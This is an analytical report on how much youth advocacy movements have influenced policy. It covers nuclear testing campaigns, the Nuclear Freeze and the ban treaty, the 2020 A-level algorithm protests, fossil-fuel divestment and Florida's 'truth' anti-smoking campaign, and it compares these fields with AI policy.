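# What youth advocacy movements have achieved in technology and risk policy

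## Who these movements were and how their influence is judged

Youth advocacy is organised campaigning by young people, many of them too young to vote, to change laws, institutions or common attitudes. In technology and risk policy, it has focused mainly on tobacco, nuclear weapons, climate change and, mostly since 2020, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Young campaigners have marched, lobbied legislators, sued governments and sat on advisory councils. Some chose their own cause and tactics, while others appeared in campaigns that a health department or charity had designed.

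The United Nations notes in *Who Are the Youth?* that youth has no universal definition, and uses ages 15 to 24 for its statistics. The Convention on the Rights of the Child covers everyone up to 18.

### Who decides, and who gets the credit

A campaign is youth-led if people under about 25 decide its aims and tactics. Campaigns that adults run for young people, or with young people as spokespersons, do not count as youth-led.

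UNAIDS's *Youth Next Level* (2024), written for the United Nations programme's own field of HIV/AIDS, sets a stricter test. To count as youth-led, an organisation must draw at least 80% of its governance, leadership, staff, spokespeople, membership and volunteers from people aged 10 to 29. A youth branch inside an adult organisation can still run youth-led work, provided the branch decides on the activities and manages any money. The condition on money is probably the most useful one for an outsider, because budgets leave records.

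Most later thinking on youth participation starts from a ladder of eight rungs that Hart (1992), in *Children's Participation*, drew up for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. On the bottom three rungs (manipulation, decoration and tokenism), young people do not really participate. Tokenism means giving them a visible role without any influence on the decision. Hart's example is a conference panel for which adults pick articulate, charming children, prepare them barely or not at all, and let the audience assume that they represent their peers. At the World Summit for Children in New York, children guided 71 national leaders around the UN building. Hart counts this modest role as genuine participation because the job was real and the children understood it. They were diplomats' children, picked for convenience, and Hart would have called it tokenism if the organisers had presented them as the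 voice of the world's children.

Mass demonstrations are harder to classify. Hart advises judging them by whether the young marchers understood the issue, cared about it and came by choice, and not dismissing them just because adults organised them.

Later writers sometimes misdescribe the top rung of Hart's ladder. *A systematic review of theories, models and frameworks used for youth engagement* describes it as total youth control, but Hart's top rung is for projects that young people start and in which they then share decisions with adults, such as a campaign for sex education by New York high-school students, who wrote their proposal with Planned Parenthood. A newer pyramid model also puts shared control at its peak, and *For Sake of Youth and for Sake of Policies and Programmes* argues that purely youth-driven work may be unrealistic in some situations. Calling a movement "youth-led"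 therefore describes who made its decisions and does not rate its quality.

Adult support affects how much credit a youth movement can be given. Adults bring salaried staff, lawyers, advertising money and access to the governor's office, which teenagers rarely have. Suppose a state agency spends heavily on advertisements featuring teenagers, and smoking then falls. The cause may have been the money, the message, or the teenagers' part in writing it. Teenagers with no budget who copy the visible part of that campaign may be copying the part that mattered least.

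The word "youth" in a title can mean very little, as one extreme case shows. In 1998, while US states were suing cigarette makers, Philip Morris created a Youth Smoking Prevention Department. According to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of the company's work on quitting smoking, the department had $100 million a year and was led by a former senior vice president for marketing and sales.

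### The four fields

**Tobacco.** For almost three decades after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, adults lectured young people about their health and tried to scare them. *Best Practices User Guide* (2010), a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes how this changed. Training in resisting peer pressure came in the early 1990s, followed by Florida's "truth" advertising campaign late in the decade and a national version from the foundation Legacy in 2000. State groups such as Students Working Against Tobacco in Oklahoma and Reality Check in New York took a similar approach. The CDC calls both groups youth-led, but its manual is written for the adults who manage tobacco programmes, so that description needs checking.

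**Nuclear weapons.** In 1957, American students set up a campus affiliate of the new National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an adult group. *The Campus Antiwar Movement That Came Before Vietnam* (2013) recounts that two years later they founded two independent bodies, the Student Peace Union and the College Peace Union. The Student Peace Union started at the University of Chicago, and its first issue was nuclear testing. Altbach's *Student Peace Union* credits it with more than 3,000 members in over a hundred chapters, which briefly made it the largest left-wing organisation on American campuses in 1960 and 1961. Brandeis University's *Nuclear Disarmament (1959-1987)* follows student activity on a single campus into the late 1980s.

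**Climate change.** Young people had joined environmental groups for decades, but the best-known wave began in 2018 with the school strikes of Fridays for Future. Law students from the Pacific islands formed Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change in 2019 to seek an opinion from the World Court. In the United States, Our Children's Trust has brought cases for young plaintiffs since 2011. Unlike the other two groups, it is a law firm run by adults. The UN Secretary-General set up a youth advisory group on climate in July 2020.

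**Digital technology and AI.** This is the youngest field and has the thinnest record. Encode, which a California high-school student founded in 2020, works on AI law. Design It For Us, a coalition of young activists, campaigns on the design of social media.

### What the fields share, and where AI differs

In tobacco, climate, nuclear weapons and AI, much of the harm arrives late or falls on people who can't vote. Most smokers start before 18, according to the CDC, and fall ill decades later. Today's schoolchildren will live with the carbon dioxide, warheads and AI systems left by older generations. In each field, someone also gains from delay. A cigarette company sells for another year, a government completes another series of nuclear tests, and an AI company releases another model before any rule applies to it.

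Being unable to vote is a serious handicap. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) reviewed the sociological research on when movements change policy. They observe that politicians fear losing their seats much more than they fear a crowd in their offices, and that groups with severely restricted democratic rights find it extremely hard to influence policy. Campaigners under 18 therefore depend on other people's votes, or on routes such as the courts, where votes matter less.

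*Can Asset-Based Community Development with Children and Youth* notes that young people also have little time to build lasting organisations or expertise, because childhood is brief. It warns that young representatives with no organisation behind them are more likely to accept an agenda that someone else has set.

AI departs from the older fields in four ways.

The most obvious difference is how fast the product changes. Cigarettes hardly changed while people campaigned against them, so a group could spend a decade on one demand. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a demand that names a particular system or technical threshold may be out of date before a legislature votes on it.

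Only a handful of companies are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In this respect AI is closer to tobacco or nuclear weapons than to climate change, which has millions of emitters. Having so few targets may help campaigners, but it makes their influence harder to measure because there are few cases to compare.

Young people are also heavy users of AI, and many of them like it. Teenagers smoked too, but anti-smoking groups did not have to concede that cigarettes had practical uses, as AI does for homework. A campaign that treats AI as only harmful will lose some of its young supporters.

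Finally, informed people disagree about the harms of AI. Some worry most about loss of human control, others about unemployment, fraud or damage to children, and some think heavy regulation would do more harm than the technology. The Surgeon General had officially identified the harms of smoking long before most young anti-smoking campaigners were born, but a youth group working on AI has to argue for its view of the problem as well as its solution. If its bill passes, that is evidence of the group's influence, but it doesn't show that the bill was wise.

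### Five outcomes to keep apart

Arguments about whether a movement "worked" often go wrong because one side is counting headlines and the other is counting statutes. Five outcomes need separate treatment:

- **Attention**: news coverage, hearings, a place on the political agenda.
- **Attitudes and norms**: what people think, and what they regard as normal. A norm is a shared view of what behaviour is acceptable, and it can change without any law.
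- **A law passed**, which includes the question of what the text contains after the amendments.
- **A law enforced**, with inspectors, penalties and money.
- **A law that lasts** through a change of government, a lawsuit or an attempt by a higher authority to override it.

Amenta and colleagues split lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it, and report that protest has the most influence on the first stage. A movement can attract plenty of attention and still fail at every later stage. Their example is the Townsend Plan, an American movement for old-age pensions, which recruited almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but could not present coherent testimony to Congress.

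Norms are hard to place in any such sequence. Amenta and Polletta's (2019) review of the cultural effects of movements cites research on patients who challenged what counts as medical knowledge and on activists who altered the content of television and film. Neither effort involved a legislature. A change in opinion can also advance a law on its own, so a campaign and a statute may both result from the same change without one having caused the other.

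A group's own goals are also a poor measure of its influence. Amenta and colleagues point out that a movement can fail to achieve its stated goal and still win a great deal for the people it represents, or achieve the goal with negligible effect. It can also provoke a backlash that leaves those people worse off.

### Attribution, and what each source can show

Attribution means establishing how much of an outcome a campaign caused, by comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose students petition a town council to ban smoking in parks, and the council does so. The students may have persuaded the council, or three neighbouring towns may have already acted and the council may have already drafted its own ban. Nobody can observe what the council would have done without the petition, so every claim of influence relies on some substitute for that observation.

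The strongest substitute is usually to compare many towns, states or countries, recording where a campaign was active and what each government did, and adjusting for wealth, party control and other likely causes. But campaigners do not choose places at random. If they organise where the government is already friendly, the comparison will overstate their influence. It can also understate it. Amenta and colleagues cite a study of the American women's suffrage movement which concluded that conditions in the states where the movement organised were good for recruiting but poor for exerting influence.

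A before-and-after survey is cheaper. Researchers put the same questions to people at two dates and report the change. On its own, this change can't separate the campaign's effect from that of other events in between, such as a tax rise or a scandal. Dropouts also distort the result. *Youth Advocacy as a Tool for Environmental and Policy Changes* (Linton, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) evaluates a San Diego programme in which adult leaders helped groups of young people to ask for better school food and parks. Only 73% of participants finished. A survey of those who finished would miss the rest, who were probably less enthusiastic.

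Court records are reliable only on who sued, what they asked for, what evidence they filed, and what the judges held and why. A judgment does not show whether the government later changed its conduct, let alone whether it did so because of the case.

Archives come closest to showing how a decision was made from the inside. Amenta and colleagues argue that a convincing historical case must show that the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or manner of implementation. That requires memos, drafts and testimony from the time. Internal papers can also reveal a motive. Looking ahead to 1999, Philip Morris wrote privately that underage smoking would continue to drive restrictions on its marketing, and that it planned to become much more involved in helping young smokers quit. In public that year, it talked about responsibility. But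 archives hold only what somebody saved. The *Student Peace Union Records* in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection fill five feet of shelf, while a group that organises through disappearing messages may leave no records.

Participants often know what nobody else does about who was in the room and why the group chose one tactic over another, but they also have every reason to overrate what they did. Former members of Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson decades later that they had been "very ahead of the curve" and had opened the way for later student movements. They may be right, but their recollection is only evidence of how they see their influence. The San Diego study has a milder form of the same problem. Eleven of its 20 groups reported that a change had followed from their advocacy, and most of that information came from the adults who had led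 them. The evaluators also interviewed 14 of the officials whom the groups had lobbied, which helps. But they had no comparison schools or neighbourhoods, so nobody can tell how many of the eleven changes would have happened anyway.

Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles covering 54 cases of a movement trying to influence the state. The influence was strong or moderate in about 70% of the cases, but most of them came from a few very large American movements. For the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 for all the others. One of those 13 found that the movement had harmed itself. Youth campaigns on technology are far more like these other movements than the three prominent ones.

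Evidence on youth campaigns in particular is thin. Millstein, Woodruff and colleagues (2016), in *Development of measures to evaluate youth advocacy for obesity prevention*, found no existing validated survey for young advocates and their adult leaders, so they wrote their own. *Between Rhetoric and Reality*, a study of South African health policy, points out that the usual frameworks for judging youth participation suit programmes better than policy. *From developmental neuroscience to policy* cites a review of 61 American projects in which young people investigated a problem such as bullying or drug use. Of these, 19 led to a new or better programme and 5 (8%) led to a policy. The projects were mainly research, so 8% is not a success rate for campaigning, but the review did include unsuccessful projects, which histories of famous movements seldom do.

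## Choosing a demand that some authority can grant: nuclear weapons and other cases

A campaign has to decide what to ask for before it marches or lobbies. It can make a narrow demand, for a specific act by someone with the power to do it, such as asking a president to sign a treaty against nuclear tests, or a broad demand, such as peace or disarmament, without specifying who should do what.

Campaign manuals usually recommend a narrow demand, which is easier to grant and lets outsiders check whether an official has granted it. A broad demand lets people join without agreeing on details, and they still have something to campaign for after a single success. The history of nuclear campaigns only partly supports the manuals' advice, because the students with the narrowest demand were asking for something the president already wanted, and winning it was one reason people left their movement.

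### Students against nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet government broke the pause at the end of August 1961. The Kennedy administration quickly resumed underground tests and began discussing tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive dust (fallout) around the world.

The Student Peace Union first campaigned on nuclear testing, but it also criticised the foreign policies of both superpowers, a position known as the "Third Camp". Altbach thinks its unusual mixture of pacifists and socialists helped it win members at colleges with little political tradition. National membership peaked at 3,500 in 1962.

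Tocsin, named after an alarm bell, first met at Harvard in October 1960. Its members liked arguing about policy and regularly had lunch with the government professors Henry Kissinger and Stanley Hoffmann, who thought them a little naive.

Fourteen students from Grinnell College in Iowa took a much simpler approach, which two of them describe in *The Grinnell 14 Go to Washington* (Coyote and Bisson, 2011). Early ideas included chaining themselves to the White House fence and emigrating, and one student wanted to fast to the death on the White House lawn. They eventually agreed to drive to Washington in November 1961 and fast for three days. Their stated aims included protesting the arms race in general, but they built the plan around support for the test-ban treaty that President Kennedy had already proposed.

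They also made sure that the men wore coats and ties, the women wore skirts and stockings, and only one student spoke to the press. They were lucky, too, that the White House reporters had little else to cover, because the Speaker of the House had just died and much of political Washington had left for his funeral in Texas. Kennedy read the stories and arranged for his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to see the students. Two of the students recalled 50 years later that 120 colleges followed with their own protests.

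The February 1962 march on Washington was much larger and asked for much more. The Harvard Crimson (1961) reported that the organisers were calling for "new directions in foreign policy" and an end to the build-up of arms and tension. Tocsin, the Student Peace Union and other groups worked together on the march, and Tocsin's leaders wrote an eight-page policy paper for members of Congress. The Harvard Crimson's *SDS Washington March Stresses Protest; Lacks Policy Program of 1962 Project*, published three years later, put attendance at 6,000 and listed two main requests, that Kennedy keep to the pause in testing and that he drop his fallout shelter programme.

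Several hundred marchers met with more than 300 congressmen and aides. According to The Harvard Crimson's report from Washington, few senators changed their minds on testing. Senator Wayne Morse called all testing immoral but told the students he would vote for it anyway. The marchers found more agreement on side issues, such as buying United Nations bonds and opposing the shelters. Long lists of demands commonly have this problem, because a politician can agree to the easier demands and refuse the most important one.

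The Grinnell students and the marchers had very different lists of demands, but both groups got into the White House, probably because each agreed with Kennedy on something he wanted to do. Michael Montross, one of the Grinnell students, instead credits his group's access to its concentration on Kennedy's proposal. But the marchers' demands were broader, and their leaders still met Bundy, science adviser Jerome Wiesner and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy also sent the marchers a message thanking them for supporting some of his proposals.

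Nor did access mean persuasion. Another Grinnell student, Bennett Bean, remembered Bundy's reply to their case as "I don't think so".

### How much the students contributed to the 1963 treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The American, Soviet and British governments agreed on it in Moscow in July 1963, and the US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19. Montross correctly points out that his group had then achieved its whole stated objective, but this doesn't show that the group helped bring the treaty about.

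The best evidence that the students had influence concerns an earlier decision, Kennedy's delay in resuming atmospheric nuclear tests. The historian Wittner (2017) picketed the White House as a student in the autumn of 1961 and for decades regarded the trip as an amusing story. Then, in the Kennedy presidential library, he found an interview with Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of the US arms control agency. Fisher said that Kennedy wanted to resume the tests but knew that many people would be deeply offended, and he mentioned the White House picketers. According to Fisher, this was why Kennedy waited until the end of April 1962, eight months after the Soviet tests began.

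An official's explanation of a decision, found in an archive, is much better evidence than a campaigner's memory. But it is still one man's recollection, and students were not the only people picketing. It also supports only a claim about delay, because Kennedy resumed the tests about ten weeks after the February march. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that the two superpowers carried out more tests in the 16 months after the Soviet Union resumed testing than in the previous 16 years.

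Students have a much weaker claim to credit for the treaty itself than other campaigners do. Wiesner later said that Women Strike for Peace, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and the chemist Linus Pauling had persuaded Kennedy to support it, and that the arms controllers inside the government had not. He did not mention students.

Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day strike on 1 November 1961, two weeks before the Grinnell fast. The organisers claimed 50,000 women in 60 cities took part, a figure the group's own historian could not verify. The women wanted an end to the arms race, but they campaigned above all on fallout, which had put radioactive strontium-90 into milk. Mothers could understand this danger without having a view on Soviet strategy. The group urged families to boycott fresh milk and explained how to use powdered milk instead. It also kept visiting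 Congress and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962.

SANE's co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, could act as a go-between for Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which no student could do. Wittner's *Looking Back* traces this work, which began when Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Cousins offered to carry a message from Kennedy as well, and spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962. Talks then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. Cousins returned in April, and after six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then pressed Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech in June 1963, announced a halt to American atmospheric tests, and reached an agreement within seven weeks. Cousins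 then ran the public campaign for ratification.

Two other causes were outside any group's control. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to reach an agreement. Fear of fallout had also been growing since the 1950s. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 77% of Americans in late 1959 wanted the pause in testing to continue, but that opposition to testing fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Campaigners therefore could not rely on that majority.

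All of these causes would have existed without the student groups, and the treaty would very probably have come at about the same time. The students may have helped to delay the atmospheric tests by some months, and their neat, reasonable protests may have been useful to a president under attack from the right, as several Grinnell veterans believe. But Todd Gitlin, who led Tocsin after the march, told Wruble in *Students and Faculty Fight Nuclear Tests* that closeness to the Kennedy administration had inflated the group's sense of its own importance.

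### What the win cost

The treaty left underground tests legal because the governments could not agree on inspections, not because campaigners had asked for too little. A ban limited to the air, the sea and space let the governments avoid the question. But the campaign had drawn much of its strength from concern about fallout, and underground tests largely kept fallout out of public view and the milk supply.

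Boyer reports that the United States tested more often in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and that some of the weapons were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The share of Americans who named war, and especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The physicist Bernard Feld concluded in 1975 that the treaty had been a disaster for arms control, although it had been a blessing for the environment.

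Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, though earlier meetings had drawn hundreds, and the group disbanded. The treaty was one reason, but Altbach writes that members also thought their leadership inadequate and saw campus activism moving elsewhere, above all to civil rights and to Students for a Democratic Society, which worked on many issues at once. The 1963 treaty had also met the most urgent goal of Women Strike for Peace, but that group turned to the Vietnam War and survived. One of its founding organisers was still asking for a complete test ban in 1988.

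Boyer also warns against blaming the public's loss of interest on the treaty alone. Relations with Moscow had improved, so nuclear war looked less likely for a time. The government was promoting nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, and nuclear strategy had become so technical that few citizens could follow it.

Wittner gives a more favourable reading in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023), where he argues that the treaty proved arms control feasible and opened the way to later agreements. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has since dropped from 70,000 to about 12,500. Both historians can be right, because they are judging different goals. Campaigners who wanted to stop fallout got nearly everything they wanted, while those who wanted to end the arms race got a first step and waited a long time for the next.

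Governments adopted a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty had still not taken effect by its thirtieth anniversary, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. States have mostly refrained from testing anyway. Based on the dates in Hall's *30 years later* (2026), only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017.

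### The Freeze and the ban treaty

The next large American movement, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, had a short demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an adult defence researcher, had written the proposal in 1980.

Only Washington and Moscow could grant a nuclear freeze, so organisers began with authorities that were easier to reach. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* reports that 59 Massachusetts towns endorsed the idea in November 1980, the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise of higher military spending. In May 1982, Reagan announced that he would negotiate a new arms treaty with Moscow, and in June between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York. The campaign thought Reagan's plan inadequate, but the plan gave him an answer to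 the demonstrators. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution with no legal force. Internal problems and Reagan's re-election in 1984 then slowed the movement, and a comparable New York demonstration in 1988 drew only 60,000 people.

School-age campaigners were visible in these years but did not direct the Freeze. A group of Vermont children and teenagers founded the Children's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1981. They collected letters to Reagan from other children and that October read more than 2,800 of them aloud outside the White House. The group appears to have been entirely youth-led. Reagan was the right person to ask, but "disarmament" was not a specific measure he could sign. Samantha Smith, a ten-year-old from Maine, became far more famous when she wrote to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov in 1982 and toured his country as his guest. Her trip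 drew enormous attention, which suited a Soviet government with good reason to look friendly, but it led to no decision about weapons.

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted at the United Nations in 2017, had given up waiting for the nuclear powers to act. They instead asked other governments to outlaw the weapons, hoping that a legal ban would make them shameful and that shame would eventually affect policy. The coalition behind the treaty, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, grew out of a federation of doctors and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Diplomats from countries such as Austria and Mexico negotiated the treaty. The UN General Assembly has passed a separate resolution encouraging young people's part in disarmament. Young people worked in the coalition and lobbied delegations, but they led neither this campaign nor the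 Freeze.

The treaty took effect in 2021, and its members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Their closing declaration rejected nuclear deterrence as a fallacy, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off a trust fund to pay for it. These governments can help victims on their own authority, but they can't remove warheads because none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The members themselves expressed alarm that reliance on nuclear deterrence is growing, so if the treaty is shaming other states into changing course, the effect is hard to see so far.

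The older agreements are in worse condition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits most of the world to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports. The main dispute was over wording about Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired earlier that year. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep to its central limits while the two sides worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced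 no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A young campaigner who wants fewer warheads therefore has to persuade a handful of decision-makers who are not negotiating. Campaigners can still make smaller nuclear demands, such as for the US provision on AI and nuclear launch, which this report covers with AI legislation.

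### Two authorities closer to hand

British school-leavers won their demand in four days in August 2020. Their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, had been cancelled because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, thought the predictions too generous and used a statistical model. For larger classes, the model did not use the predicted grades. It took the school's spread of grades from recent years, adjusted it for the current year group's earlier results, and assigned grades in rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could therefore miss out on one, whatever grade her teachers had predicted. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools.

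The results came out on Thursday 13 August, and about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Pupils protested in London and other cities, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On Saturday the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, ruled out a reversal. On Monday he and Ofqual gave every pupil the teachers' grade, or the algorithm's grade where that was higher.

This demand was unusually easy to grant. One minister and one regulator could do it by announcement, and the replacement grades were already on file. Universities were filling places that week, so delay hurt the government too. Everyone affected also knew exactly how they had been harmed, because they had received their grades by letter or email.

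The protesters had a lot of help. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days before the English results, which made it much harder to argue that nothing could change. Government MPs were hearing from angry parents, and lawyers were preparing cases. The marches gave the story its pictures and slogan, but nobody can separate their effect from these other pressures. The reversal also had drawbacks. Top grades rose from about a quarter of entries the year before to well over a third, and some university courses had more qualified applicants than places. The reversal set no rule for the next algorithm a public body might use. The pupils had not asked for one, and most of them left for university a few weeks later.

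Students campaigning for fossil-fuel divestment also took their demand to a nearby authority, asking their own universities' trustees to sell shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania started one of the first campaigns in about 2010, and 350.org, an adult-run climate organisation, spread the idea nationally from 2012. Trustees can grant this demand with a vote, but many resisted for years. Swarthmore's board refused in 2015. Harvard's president announced in 2021, nine years into the campaign there, that the university no longer invested directly in such companies and would let its remaining indirect investments expire. Campaigners now count more than 1,600 institutions worldwide with some kind of divestment commitment and combined assets above $40 trillion. That sum covers everything the institutions own, and fossil-fuel shares were usually a small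 part of it.

The evidence suggests that divestment has little financial effect on companies. When a university sells its shares, someone else buys them, and the company loses no money. The company is harmed only if so many investors refuse its shares that the price falls and raising new money becomes more expensive. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied the earlier boycott of companies operating in apartheid South Africa and found little discernible effect on their market value. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated that divestment by socially minded investors changes the cost of capital too little to affect companies' investment decisions. They recommend that investors keep their shares and use their voting rights.

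The evidence on reputation is better. In an Oxford University study of fossil-fuel divestment, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) also expected little direct financial damage, but thought stigma was the larger threat to the companies. Restrictive laws had followed almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed, including those on tobacco and South Africa. They could not show that divestment caused the laws, since public anger may have produced both the campaigns and the laws. Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) analysed tens of thousands of news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and found that once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention as the divestment campaign spread. Shell warned investors in its 2017 annual report that divestment could harm its share price and access to capital, but companies list many risks that never materialise.

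Divestment thus resembles the nuclear ban treaty. In both cases, campaigners asked a body they could influence for a decision it had the power to make, and relied on reputational pressure to change the behavior of a body they could not reach. They won the decision both times, but the effect on oil companies is unproven, and there has so far been no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Such campaigns can still be worthwhile, but a group that runs one should not treat a trustees' vote to divest as a cut in emissions.

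### Signs of a badly chosen demand

One early sign of an unclear demand is that bystanders repeat it wrongly. In December 1960, Tocsin's members walked around Harvard explaining their position and asked sympathisers to wear blue armbands. About a thousand people did, but The Harvard Crimson (1960) found many onlookers unsure what the group stood for. Tocsin wanted a "unilateral initiative", meaning small, controlled American steps to lower tension. People heard "unilateral disarmament", a different and much less popular idea, and one group of students shouted about appeasement from a balcony. Campaigners who ask for a "pause" in AI can expect the same confusion unless they say from the start what would stop, who would have to stop, and what would let it start again.

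A campaign may also take its demand to people who cannot grant it. Several senators told the marchers of 1962 that only the president could decide on nuclear testing. The senators may have been dodging, but they were largely right, and the students had spent much of their effort on more than 300 congressional appointments. Aides told the students that letters from voters were heavily in favour of new tests, and advised them to change that balance if they wanted influence. When an official can grant a demand but hears mostly from its opponents, the demand may be sound but made too early.

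A demand is also suspect if the target could accept it without changing anything. In 2022 the five main nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Three of them repeated the statement in Shenzhen in 2026, having agreed to no new limits on their arsenals in between. An AI company can endorse "responsible development" just as easily. Agreeing to publish its test results before each release would be harder, because anyone could see whether it had kept its promise.

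Finally, a group should be able to say what it would ask for next if its demand were granted. Michael Horwatt, the Grinnell students' spokesman, had hoped that their success would lead to a peace studies programme at the college. This was a modest request to an authority that knew them all by name, but Horwatt recalled that their unity had gone "because the challenge was over".

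## Changing what people think is normal: the anti-smoking campaigns

Changing what people think is normal doesn't require a president's signature or a vote by trustees. The best-studied attempt is "truth", an anti-smoking campaign that Florida launched in 1998 and a national foundation took up in 2000. It relied on industry denormalisation, which means attacking an industry's conduct rather than its customers' behaviour. The campaign told teenagers that cigarette companies were lying to them, whereas earlier campaigns had told them that cigarettes would kill them.

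### How Florida's campaign worked

The money came from the tobacco companies. Florida had sued them over the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1997 the four largest settled for $11.3 billion over 25 years. Governor Lawton Chiles insisted that $200 million of it go to a two-year programme against youth smoking. *Tobacco Control in Florida 1999-2011* (Kennedy, Sullivan and colleagues, 2011) describes a "vilification clause" in the settlement, which barred the programme from attacking the industry. Some people in Florida also worried that the companies had accepted the two-year limit because they expected the programme to fail in that time, which would let them argue that prevention doesn't work. The clause and the time limit both ended in September 1998, because Florida's agreement entitled it to any better terms that another state won, and Texas had just won better terms.

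Chiles ran the programme from his own office with $70.5 million for the first year. About a third of that paid for advertising, according to Orlando Weekly's *Disarming the smoking guns*. The advertising agency, Crispin & Porter, had never worked on a public health campaign. Its interviewers talked to teenagers in shopping malls and skate parks and found that all of them already knew smoking was deadly. For many, the danger was part of the appeal, because smoking showed that they made their own decisions. Another health warning might have made cigarettes more attractive. The agency decided that teenagers needed a different way to rebel. Attacking the cigarette companies gave them one, because if the companies manipulate people into smoking, then smoking isn't a sign of independence.

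In one advertisement, students phoned the marketing manager of Lucky Strike and asked what was so lucky about the brand. In another, they called a Hollywood producer's office to suggest a warning label for films that glamorise smoking, and the secretary hung up on them. A billboard showed a grey-haired "tobacco executive" in a bikini. The state bought time on MTV and during the Super Bowl, whereas earlier anti-smoking campaigns had often relied on free slots that few teenagers saw.

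About 500 teenagers attended a summit in early 1998 to discuss the campaign's direction. The programme also built a membership organisation, Students Working Against Tobacco (SWAT). About two years later, the programme's director told Bracken, who was reporting for Youth Today, that SWAT had a youth-led board in each of Florida's 67 counties and between 6,000 and 10,000 members. Students across the state elected a board of 71, which met three times a year. Portner watched one of the board's meetings for *Florida's Four-Pronged Attack on Teen Smoking Pays Off* (1999). Members discussed buying tobacco shares to get into a shareholders' meeting, and posting blank subscription cards back to magazines that ran cigarette advertisements so that the magazines would have to pay the postage.

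### What the teenagers decided

The National Cancer Institute (2020) describes Florida's campaign as "designed by young people for their peers". Samuel Adams, a high-school student who led a session at the second summit in 1999, told Orlando Weekly that he and other teenagers had come up with the whole idea.

Adults on both sides knew that campaigns could attack the cigarette industry before anyone asked Florida's teenagers for their views. California had pioneered these attacks and Massachusetts had adopted them. The cigarette companies had seen California's campaign, which is why they wanted the vilification clause in Florida's settlement. The agency wrote and produced the advertisements and never planned to have teenagers make them. Graham Hall, a market researcher at the 1999 summit, thought an advertisement made by teenagers would be "incredibly simplistic" and wouldn't work on other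 teenagers.

Teenagers had real power over the advertising. The Christian Science Monitor's *Teenagers Taking Charge In Antismoking Campaign*, published in July 1998, reported that an all-teenage board directed the campaign and that no advertisement would air unless its members thought it would work on their peers. The first set of advertisements changed substantially after teenagers commented on them. SWAT members also elected their own leaders and planned their own protests.

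Bracken's phrase "partly youth-driven" describes this campaign better than "youth-led". The governor and the companies had settled its purpose and budget before the first summit, and adults also chose the agency, the school lessons and the amount of policing. On Hart's ladder of participation, it would be at about the sixth of eight rungs, where adults start a project and share decisions with young people.

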